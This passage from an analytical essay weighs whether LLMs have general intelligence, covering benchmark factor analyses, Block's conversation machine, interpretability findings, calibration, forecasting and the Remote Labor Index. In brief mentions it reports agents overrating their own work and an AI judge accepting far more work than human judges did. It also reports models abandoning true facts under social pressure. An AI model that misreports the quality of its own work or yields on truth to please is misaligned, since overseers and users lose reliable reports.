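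Krakauer's title refers to a change over time. He divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks, leaving out the science questions:

| Period | Models | Share explained by first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer suggests that general ability peaked when every company was relying on larger models and more data, and that models then began to specialise. He notes that a second component seems to separate deep reasoning from broad recall.

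Four models are far too few to establish this, as he acknowledges. For the previous period, he shuffled the scores of its seven models so that the benchmarks were unrelated, and in one shuffle out of twenty the first component still explained at least 64% of the variance. Chance would produce such a figure more often with only four models, so 64% might mean little. Correlations also weaken once most models score above 90% on a benchmark, even if the models' abilities haven't changed, because the remaining differences are small and largely accidental.

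The earlier fall is better supported, though the sample is still small. On the five core benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. But reasoning models cannot have caused this fall, because it happened before they arrived.

Krakauer also subtracts the first component and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as a trade-off, in which models gain in one ability by losing in another. But subtracting the component would produce much the same result without any trade-off. Because all five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, what is left of a model's five scores must add up to about zero, so if some are above average, others must be below. When five quantities have equal variances and add up to exactly zero, their average correlation is −0.25. It may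 still mean something that competition mathematics correlates with doctoral-level science, and school arithmetic with short programs.

A more basic problem is that a principal component describes how systems differ, not what any one of them can do. If ten pocket calculators differed only in speed and were timed on addition, multiplication and square roots, one component would explain nearly all the variation, though none of the calculators would have general intelligence. Conversely, if every model became expert in every subject, the remaining differences might have no common factor. Krakauer's analysis usefully describes how LLMs have differed from one another, but neither the 90% nor the fall to 64% is enough to establish whether any of them has general intelligence.

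### Achievement and uneven ability

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac carried out a similar analysis in 2024 with a much larger sample of 591 models and 12 benchmarks. As Krakauer summarises it, they also found a strong general factor, which explained about 66% of the variance, but concluded that it reflected achievement rather than intelligence. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has built up, from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems. Ilić and Gignac thought the models' scores fitted the crystallised kind, found little evidence of the fluid kind, and proposed the name "artificial general achievement".

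Their reading was persuasive for models of that generation because it explained why systems that did well on exams could solve almost none of Chollet's puzzles. But the evidence for it is old, and the games in ARC-AGI-3 test fluid reasoning and were designed so that knowledge would help as little as possible. A system that learns these games as efficiently as a person has something more than achievement, unless its training included a lot of practice on similar games.

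*ARC-AGI-3*, a technical report from the foundation that built the test, gives a narrower version of the same diagnosis. It argues that reasoning models do well in subjects that their training covers thoroughly and where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming, while human reasoning is not tied to knowledge of a subject in this way. That would explain why the same system can be very good at one task and very bad at another. The claim about people seems too strong, since a good lawyer may reason badly about engines, though she can usually learn enough about them to improve.

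GPT-5.6 Sol shows how uneven a model's ability can be. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics but did poorly at two-dimensional puzzle games. OpenAI partly attributed the poor results to the standard set-up, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move. Keeping that reasoning tripled the score from 7.8%, but the new score was still less than a quarter of the human baseline, so the set-up explains only part of the weakness.

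Chen and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that people's abilities are uneven too. A mathematician who was helpless at puzzle games would surprise her friends, but they would still think she was intelligent.

This is a good answer to anyone who points to a single weak subject. It works less well when the weakness is within a subject the model is supposed to be good at. The 2025 models, for example, read one medical picture correctly and then misread a different picture under the same question. A person's gaps are also easier to predict, as the reader on Daily Nous said of her errors, and she can fill many of them with a few weeks of effort. Developers can sometimes fill a model's gaps quickly too. GPT-5.6 Sol's weakness at puzzle games largely disappeared in its successor within a few months.

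## Whether the same answers can come from a lesser process

A system may learn unfamiliar tasks quickly and still work very differently from a person. The rebuttal's title, "Statistical approximation is not general intelligence", depends on that possibility. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that different processes can produce similar behaviour, which they call a central insight of cognitive psychology. They think people who rely on the Turing test repeat an error of the behaviourists, psychologists who studied behaviour without reference to mental states.

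A difference in process is not enough to support their conclusion, though. A sundial and a quartz watch tell the time using different principles, but the sundial is worse because it fails at night. Similarly, a critic of LLMs has to show that the process inside them is worse than ours in some way that matters to intelligence.

### Pigeons and photographs

Marcus and colleagues give the example of a 1964 experiment in which Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to peck a key only when a photograph contained a person. Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) later wrote that the birds learned quickly and well. The birds could also sort photographs they had never seen. Marcus and colleagues point out that this performance does not imply abstraction or flexible reasoning outside the task.

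They are right that a pigeon can sort photographs as a person would without having a person's concept of a human being. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) think that pigeons typically reduce such categories to a few visual features. Those features are enough for sorting photographs, but not for much else that people do with the concept. Pigeons also have great trouble learning to tell whether a dot lies inside or outside a closed curve, which people see at a glance.

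But researchers learned about these limits largely by giving pigeons other pictures and other tasks, so the evidence that the pigeon's process is a lesser one is itself behavioural. This counts against Marcus and colleagues' statement that behavioural similarity alone gives "no insight" into the underlying processes. Similarity across a wide range of behaviours reveals more about those processes than a single match, which reveals little. *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024) defends this use of behaviour. Psychologists design some tests to reveal inner processing, such as the false-belief task, which checks whether someone understands that another person can believe something untrue.

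The pigeon also fails the essay's standard because it has no breadth. A closer parallel to an LLM would be a bird that sorted photographs, held a conversation and solved olympiad problems. Few people would be confident that such a bird relied on a few visual features.

### Block's conversation machine

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, made a more ambitious argument. He imagined a version of the look-up table that Maudlin later used against the essay, and described how it would hold a conversation:

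1. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would.
2. A judge types a sentence. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence.
3. The judge replies. The machine keeps only the conversations that match everything so far, picks one and types its next line, and so on until the hour is up.

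The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that the only intelligence in its replies is the programmers'. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, and who looks like a genius to anyone who doesn't know how he does it.

This proves that intelligence must be more than the capacity to give sensible replies, and that how a system produces its replies can matter. It does not prove that a system must work as we do to be intelligent. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that the Martians were intelligent because psychologists discovered that their minds used quite different mechanisms from ours. In his view, only some kinds of process rule out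 intelligence. He thinks his machine's process does because it lacks a certain "richness", which he admits he cannot define.

He also says that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's does not belong to the parents. Nobody wrote an LLM's replies in advance, so it is not the machine that Block describes. His argument therefore makes it reasonable to ask about an LLM's inner process, but does not answer the question. Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's conclusion even for the machine Block describes, arguing that its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If Ben-Yami is right, a sufficiently searching conversation would reveal that the machine is not intelligent.

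Block needs his machine to be possible only in logic. In practice, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the resources such a table needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) turns this into a measure. For a table with m entries of b bits each, the score is

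I = log₂(m) / (m × b)

A table with 1,024 entries of 10 bits each scores 10 / 10,240, or about 0.001, and larger tables score lower. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible conversations of 100 words, and a table that covered them all would score about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. An LLM with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up only 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so it cannot be storing a reply to every possible conversation.

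Block anticipated this objection too. People get bored, misread sentences and ramble, so a machine that only had to converse as well as most people might manage with fewer stored conversations and "a bag of tricks" like those of the chatbot ELIZA. This hybrid is much closer to what Marcus and colleagues suspect LLMs are, which have absorbed a great deal of text and many of its patterns. But Block concedes that tricks only delay the point at which there are too many possibilities to handle. A hybrid should therefore do well in short, ordinary exchanges and fail at long or strange ones. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are strange enough to be a fair test, and the best models of late 2026 do well at them.

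### How models and people judged news sites

Marcus and colleagues rely mainly on one experiment for direct evidence about LLMs, which Quattrociocchi helped to run. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, asked six models to decide whether news sites were reliable. The models were Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model read the text of 2,286 English-language homepages and was given no definition of "reliable". For each site it returned a verdict, a political label and some keywords to explain its choice. The researchers compared the verdicts with those of NewsGuard, a company whose experts rate news sites by published standards. NewsGuard rated 1,188 of the sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

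The models recognised between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites. They were less consistent on the reliable ones, of which GPT-4o mini rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. These figures imply that Llama 4 Maverick agreed with NewsGuard on between 75% and 80% of all sites. A program that called every site reliable would have agreed on 52%. The models more often rejected reliable sites that leaned right. Loru and colleagues suspect that the training data link right-wing language with misinformation.

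The models also did fairly well when they saw only a site's web address. Their performance was measured by F1 score, which combines the share of relevant cases a system finds with the share of its finds that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. Gemini's score fell only from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. The models were evidently relying largely on what they had already learned about each site. Loru and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may be recalling associations instead of evaluating content. But a person asked about a famous newspaper would also go by its reputation, which is sensible unless the paper has recently changed.

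In a laboratory in Rome, 50 people without training in fact-checking each judged six Italian news sites. They chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, rated the site on each criterion and said whether or not it was reliable. Agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps, and the researchers could compare the results for 27 sites.

People and agents both put factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favoured transparency about who owns and funds a site, while people often ranked this last and gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. The agents recognised every unreliable site but rejected many reliable ones, while the people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The agents rejected 77% of the sites that the people trusted.

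The experiment therefore shows that people and models prefer different criteria, but it hardly shows that the models' criteria are worse. Loru and colleagues acknowledge that professional fact-checkers also look into who owns a site. The people in the experiment went largely by tone and style, which is close to the reliance on surface features that Marcus and colleagues attribute to LLMs. Loru and colleagues suggest that people put accuracy first because they think about content, and that models do so because of word associations, but they did not measure this difference. Their evidence about how the models reached their verdicts consists of rankings and keywords that the models wrote.

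Marcus and colleagues describe the results in ways that the paper's main text does not support. They write that models often matched the human evaluators under identical conditions. The models often matched NewsGuard's experts, but in the direct comparison with the human participants, they disagreed about most of the sites that the participants trusted. They also write that people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement when the evidence was mixed, while models remained confident even when the input signalled uncertainty. But the participants had to answer yes or no, and the models had to choose one of two labels. The main text reports no confidence ratings, no option to abstain and no test in which the researchers flagged some evidence as uncertain.

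The claim could still be true, but it needs other evidence. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) describes an experiment better suited to testing it. People and three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the logic of the same comments on news stories and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. Some received a label saying whether a human or an AI had written the comments. According to the paper's full title, these labels biased people's judgements more than the models'. If people relied on reasons and models on superficial cues, we would expect the labels to bias the models more.

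### Epistemia and the seven fault lines

Loru and colleagues call the difference they describe "epistemia", which they define as an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) develop the idea in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together and gets a fluent answer. She feels she knows the answer, although she has not weighed any evidence and, in the authors' view, neither has the chatbot.

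They say that epistemia would persist even if the answers were accurate and the model's stated confidence were well calibrated. Epistemia is therefore a reasonable warning to users but a poor test of intelligence. A patient who accepts a doctor's verdict also gets an answer without doing the work, and we learn nothing about the doctor's intelligence from that. To use epistemia against the essay, Marcus and colleagues also have to claim that the model itself does not evaluate anything. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc support that claim by dividing judgement into seven stages and identifying a "fault line" between people and LLMs at each.

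| Fault line | People | LLMs, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social experience | Start from text |
| Parsing | Recognise objects, people and situations | Cut text into fragments |
| Experience | Use memories, concepts and an intuitive grasp of physics and other minds | Use statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have emotions, goals and values | Have no aims of their own |
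| Causality | Reason about causes and what would happen otherwise | Rely on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Must always produce an answer |
| Value | Care about the result and answer for mistakes | Have nothing at stake |

Some of these differences matter little to the essay's argument. Chen and colleagues do not require a system to have goals of its own, so they could accept the authors' account of motivation and value and still call an LLM intelligent. Grounding and parsing concern how information enters a system, and a poor source may or may not lead to poor judgement. The claims about causality and metacognition matter more because they imply that LLMs will make particular kinds of mistake.

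Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc also argue from the way an LLM generates text. They describe it as a random walk, in which the model repeatedly picks the next word, or fragment of a word, from the probabilities

P(next word | all the words so far)

They infer that an LLM's conclusion is only the end of a path and not the result of an evaluation. But the formula applies to anything that writes one word after another. Someone who knew a mathematician well enough could assign a probability to each word she might type next, and her proof would also be a path through these probabilities. The formula describes the output and leaves open whether the probabilities come from a table, shallow associations or working the problem out.

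Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning about fluent answers but object to the comparison between people and models. They say the person has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions, while the model is considered without the search tools, users and organisations that normally surround it. Individual people often mistake correlations for causes, misjudge their own confidence and fail to suspend judgement. Written records, replication and hostile reviewers make up for much of this. For example, the people in Loru and colleagues' experiment lacked such support, and their verdicts did not indicate what the experts thought.

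Cabitza and Colombo deny that LLMs understand what they write, so their objection is not a defence of the essay. They compare LLMs to telescopes and databases, which contribute to knowledge without knowing anything, and would rather assess the whole practice in which people prompt, check and use a model. For the dispute about general intelligence, their objection means that an unaided model should be compared with an unaided person, or a model that has tools and checks with a person who has her own.

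### Different routes to the same ability

Chen and colleagues accept that LLMs may work very differently from people. Johnson quotes the conclusion that there are "more kinds of minds than we had previously entertained". Block makes the same point with his Martians, and it is a good answer to anyone who argues from this difference alone that LLMs aren't intelligent.

Another reply is that human thought may also rest on regularities learned from experience. Children learn the grammar of their language largely from the sentences they hear. Kepler found his laws of planetary motion by studying tables of observations. The word "statistical" describes where a system's knowledge comes from, and that knowledge may be shallow or deep. A reader on Daily Nous objected that a baby needs far less language than an LLM, and concluded that the baby recognises patterns while the LLM depends on sheer quantity.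 This difference is good evidence that the two learn differently, but it doesn't show which understands more in the end.

Chen and colleagues add that language is humanity's most powerful tool for "compressing and capturing knowledge about reality", so a system that learned language thoroughly could learn a lot about the world. Salvaggio, who quotes the passage, replies that readers supply the knowledge when they interpret the words. That is harder to believe of a long calculation that gives the right number than of a consoling letter, where it may well be true.

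Maudlin's objection is the best answer to the essay's rule that we should infer intelligence from behaviour in machines as we do in people. He thinks how a system came about is legitimate evidence. On Daily Nous he adds that he would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence than a computer that behaved the same way, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did, while a large team of engineers built the computer. This answers the charge of prejudice against machines, since he would treat two silicon systems differently because of their histories.

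A system's history matters because it affects how likely the system would be to behave the same way without intelligence. Developers train LLMs on human writing, so one would expect them to sound human even if they understood nothing, whereas nobody trained the alien to sound human. But developers also train LLMs on mathematical and programming problems and reward correct answers, which gives less reason to expect answers that only sound right.

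Maudlin goes too far when he writes that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being larger than the visible universe. They prove this only if they are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute. But he also says the inference fails given what we now know about how computers work. That leaves open whether better knowledge of what happens inside LLMs could change his mind.

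### What researchers have found inside models

*Representation in large language models* (2025) poses the question in a form that experiments can test. An LLM might use internal representations, which are states that stand for things such as cities or quantities, or it might rely on memorisation and a kind of table look-up. Interpretability researchers, who study what a model computes between input and output, have found evidence of both.

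In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a representation of Texas and then answered "Austin". When they replaced the Texas representation with the one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". A stored answer to the original question would not have changed. But they also found that the model used a direct association between Dallas and Austin alongside the two-step route.

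Its arithmetic was a similar mixture. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another, using what the researchers describe as a look-up table for pairs of digits. Combining the two still works for sums the model has never seen. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which it had not used. This mismatch supports Loru and colleagues' worry about the gap between output and process, but it also weakens their own use of the keywords that models gave as reasons.

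Vafa, Chang and colleagues found something closer to pure approximation in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a model of the same general design as an LLM on simulated planetary orbits, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. Then they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets and looked for a formula that fitted its answers. The formulas they found were nonsensical, varied from one sample of solar systems to another, and looked nothing like Newton's law of gravitation. The model had learned to continue orbits without learning the principle behind them. This is the best illustration so far of what the rebuttal means by statistical approximation, though the model was small and had seen only orbits.

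*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) describes two other results that support different conclusions. In one, researchers could read from a model's internal states what the model took each character in a story to believe, which suggests more than word association. In the other, researchers could tell from internal activity whether a model was relying on its training or on information in the prompt, but the model was not consistent in which it used.

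These findings are evidence against the claim that LLMs use only surface correlations, and equally against the assumption that a right answer comes from the principle a person would use. They are far from a complete account. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the models they could trace in such detail were much weaker than those of late 2026.

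### Do models know when they don't know?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc's most testable claim is that LLMs "lack metacognition entirely", cannot realise that they do not know something and must always produce an answer. They regard a model's "I'm not sure" as words with no internal signal of confidence behind them.

An LLM must always produce some next word, but the words can be "I don't know", so its design does not force it to guess. GPT-4o mostly declined to answer when Gu and colleagues removed the medical pictures. Lindsey and colleagues also found the kind of signal that is supposed to be missing. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of internal features leads the model to decline questions by default, and other features switch this off when the model recognises a name. The model said which sport Michael Jordan plays but declined to guess for an invented name. The researchers could make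 it invent an answer by artificially activating the features for recognised names. The signal can also fail without interference, when the model recognises a person's name but doesn't know the fact asked about. The mechanism is crude, but it does monitor something about what the model knows.

Newer models differ widely in how often they decline to answer instead of guessing wrongly. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculates the percentage it got wrong instead of declining. A model that always answered would score 100%. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

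These figures refute the claim that all LLMs must guess. They also support a narrower version of the rebuttal, because one of the strongest models still gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it could not answer correctly. A low rate does not prove self-knowledge, because a model that declined every question would score 0%, so one also has to check how many questions a model gets right. The wide range suggests that guessing depends heavily on developers' training choices and is not fixed by the basic method of predicting words.

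Models can also give way too easily. Sokol and colleagues tried to talk eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 out of five well-established facts, without offering evidence against them. Some of the older models agreed that Barcelona was the capital of Spain after the user appealed to friendship and trust. Others gave up on a round Earth or on 2 + 2 = 4 after sceptical arguments about whether they could really know anything. The newer models held out longer, but not always. This weakness is almost the opposite of staying confident when one ought to doubt. Sokol and colleagues count suspending judgement as giving in, whereas Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc treat being able to suspend it as a human strength. Both can be right, since good judgement includes knowing when to doubt.

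Forecasting tests this well because forecasters must state how likely an event is, and nobody can look up the answer in advance. Under one common scoring rule, the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a type of event happens 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says 70% has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while one who always says 100% averages 0.30. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a different formula, but it also penalizes overconfidence.

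AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. In a separate comparison, ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, Ben Wilson of Metaculus reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). The gap had been about 20 points a year before.

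Systems as overconfident as Marcus and colleagues describe could hardly have done so well. The software around the models may explain some of this success, since developers can average many forecasts or correct a model's habitual overconfidence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc could also reply that well-judged probabilities are not the same as awareness of one's own uncertainty. But then their theory would no longer predict that models stay confident where people withhold judgment, which is the behaviour Marcus and colleagues offer as their concrete evidence of a lesser process.

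## Performance on paid and professional work

Clients and employers judge finished work, and most do not care how it was produced. If LLMs have general intelligence, one would expect people to be able to give them a wide range of paid jobs. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that this has not happened. Their longer version makes this case in one paragraph, citing four works published between 2023 and 2025, none of which tests whether a model can do a job. Two estimate which tasks AI could affect, one forecasts productivity, and one examines what companies have gained so far.

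### Tasks that AI could speed up

Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that the best systems "can reliably perform only a small fraction of the tasks" that typical occupations require. They cite two papers on how exposed different jobs are to AI, but neither measured reliability.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, used a US government database of the tasks people do in about a thousand occupations. They counted a task as exposed if access to an LLM would at least halve the time a worker needs to do it, without lowering the quality. Human annotators and GPT-4 judged this from written descriptions, and no model attempted the tasks. The researchers estimated that about 15% of tasks were exposed to an LLM on its own, and between 47% and 56% to an LLM with software built around it.

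A lawyer might draft contracts in half the time with a model that makes a mistake in every draft, because she can quickly correct the mistakes. Her task counts as exposed even though the model cannot do it reliably. Any task that a model can do reliably by itself should also count as exposed, so the exposed share is at most an upper limit on the share of tasks AI can do alone. A limit of 15% would support the rebuttal's sentence, at least for an early 2023 LLM without added software. A limit of about half, for an LLM with added software, does not show whether the true share is small.

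*How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) offers even less support for the rebuttal. Felten and colleagues took 52 human abilities, such as understanding speech, and used crowdworkers' ratings of how closely language modelling relates to each. They then scored every occupation by how much it depends on the related abilities. Telemarketers scored highest, with several kinds of university teacher close behind. The scores rank occupations against one another and don't measure what fraction of tasks AI can do. The paper also leaves open whether AI would replace people in high-scoring occupations or help them.

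### How Acemoglu arrives at 0.66%

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, forecasts how much AI will raise total factor productivity, which is the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. He relies on a theorem by Charles Hulten. It implies that the gain for the whole economy is roughly the share of the economy that a technology affects, multiplied by the average cost saving there. Acemoglu's estimate has three main ingredients:

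1. About 20% of the work in the US economy, weighted by wages, is exposed to AI. This figure comes from Eloundou and colleagues.
2. Companies will find it profitable to automate about 23% of the exposed work within ten years. This comes from a study of computer vision. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all work.
3. AI cuts labour costs in the affected tasks by about 27%, the average from experiments with early AI assistants. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving is about 14.4%.

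The result is 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%. This is the total for ten years, less than 0.07% a year.

Acemoglu calls this an upper estimate, but it applies only to AI like the systems in his sources. A machine that could do almost any cognitive task would change every number in the calculation. If all three factors were twice as large, the gain would be eight times as large, or about 5.3%. He also leaves out what AI might contribute through scientific discoveries.

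That makes the forecast a poor premise for the rebuttal. Acemoglu estimates AI's economic effect by assuming the limits of early AI tools. Quattrociocchi and colleagues then use the small effect he predicts as evidence that AI is limited, which is circular. Acemoglu's estimate also depends on *GPTs are GPTs*, the source of his first number.

### The report behind the 95% figure

The fourth source is *The GenAI Divide: State of AI in Business 2025*, from NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that develops infrastructure for AI agents. (The rebuttal's reference list mistakenly gives the author as a person, "Nanda, M.") Its best-known claim is that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Marcus and colleagues write more cautiously that only a minority of firms report economically meaningful returns, but they call this "difficult to reconcile with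 claims of general intelligence".

NANDA's researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects. People at conferences are not a random sample of managers, and the research took only about six months, a short time for a new tool to affect profits. The 95% is also easy to misread. Of the organisations, 60% had looked into an AI tool built for a particular task, 20% had tried one and 5% had put one into regular use. By these figures, a quarter of those that tried one went on to use it. About 40% of organisations had deployed general chatbots. In more than 90% of companies, employees used their own chatbot accounts for work, whether or not the company had bought anything.

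NANDA's explanation for the failures is more useful to the rebuttal than the 95% figure. Managers complained that the tools did not remember feedback or adapt to how the company worked. Hendrycks and colleagues had found the same weakness in GPT-5, which they gave a score of zero for storing new information. But NANDA's explanation is based on interviews, and the project has an interest in it because NANDA promotes agents that learn and remember.

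### Real freelance projects

A much better test of the claim about jobs appeared four months before the rebuttal, which does not cite it. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, most of them through the website Upwork. The projects include jewellery design, animated advertisements, floor plans, computer games and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, the average was 28.9 hours, and the median price was $200.

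An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human judges compare the result with the freelancer's and accept it only if it fulfils the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would take it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring each project with a detailed checklist, but found that work could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

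Only 2.5% of the best agent's work was acceptable when the benchmark launched, but scores have since risen quickly. The table shows the best published result at each stage, with each percentage converted to a number of projects.

| Date | Best agent | Projects accepted | Score (%) | Budget per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5 | $30 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 10 | 4.2 | – |
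| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8 | $150 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3 | – |

The July score was initially 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. A score of 16.1% would mean that judges had accepted 35 of them. The later figure of 15.8% appears in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with the company Scale AI. The November score comes from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model.

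Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. High agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree on 0.97² + 0.03², or about 94%, of them. The judges were surely right that the early agents failed at most of the work, but their agreement rate does not show how consistently they treated borderline cases, which matter more now that scores are approaching one half.

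Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client, which probably raised the AI systems' scores. They also left out back-end programming because judges could not easily inspect it in a web browser, and this probably lowered the scores.

### What one person would score

Human freelancers score 100% on the index by definition, but no individual earned that score. The projects came from a large pool of specialists, each working in their own trade. An architect who also had to design the ring and animate the advertisement would probably fail at both. Mazeika and colleagues write that Hendrycks and colleagues compare a machine with one well-educated adult, while the index compares it with "an aggregate of diverse human specializations".

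Almost everyone would fail most of the projects, and few people could match Fable 5.2's 41%. A system can therefore fail most of them and still have general intelligence as Chen and colleagues understand it.

The early results are more damaging to the essay's expert tier, which includes competent creative and practical reasoning. When Chen and colleagues published, the best agent completed about one project in 25 on a test of mostly creative and practical work. Scale Labs found that 45.6% of the failures at launch involved poor quality, including drawings that looked like a child's, 35.7% involved incomplete work, such as videos that broke off early, and 14.8% involved inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape between views. Changing a house's shape between drawings suggests a lack of depth in the task itself, unlike an architect's inability to make jewellery, which is a gap in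 breadth.

Other tests from the same month gave a very different impression. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* compares the Remote Labor Index with two others:

| Test | Kind of work | Average human time | Best score, February 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74 |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | 2 hours | 30 |
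| Remote Labor Index | Mostly visual products | 29 hours | 4 |

Experts compare the AI's work with a person's in both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, so the method of judging does not explain the difference between 74% and 4%. The length of the work does not fully explain it either, because APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks but its scores fall between the other two. Its designers chose tasks that were hard for models. In February 2026, people could cite GDPval to show that AI could do professional work, or the Remote Labor Index to show that it could not. Models were good at professional writing but bad at professional design, so the rebuttal is right that success in one kind of work did not guarantee success in the other.

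### How much of the rise came from better models

The agents were given more resources as the models improved. In the first round, each agent had a budget of $30 per project and worked either from a command line or in a simulated desktop. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip and a computer with more than 30 professional programs for design, video, sound and documents. The budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

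The Center also added a second agent to act as a demanding client. This critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks the work against the brief, and the first agent revises the work until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out. The Center added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work and rarely examine it critically.

The older models' scores still come from the older set-ups, so the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% reflects both better models and better test conditions, in unknown proportions. Comparisons within a round are fairer. In July, Fable 5 had the same tools and the same kind of critic as Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3%. Fable 5's budget was three times as large, but the Center had set both budgets so that most projects would finish without reaching the limit. In Anthropic's November comparison, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra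 20.8% and Fable 5.1 17.9%. With 240 projects, a score near 41% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so Fable 5.2's lead is real, but the order of the other three could easily be due to chance.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that LLMs depend on people to evaluate and correct their work. Using a machine as the critic answers part of this complaint. It also confirms that the complaint had a basis, because a single agent working alone was bad at noticing its own mistakes. Whether to treat the two agents as one system is partly a matter of taste. Someone who puts work aside and later checks it more critically is still considered one person.

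The Center also tried replacing its human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent until its acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%, then used it to judge two newer models. The agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, almost three times the 6.25% that people accepted. For Opus 4.8, the agent accepted 18.8% and people accepted 8.33%.

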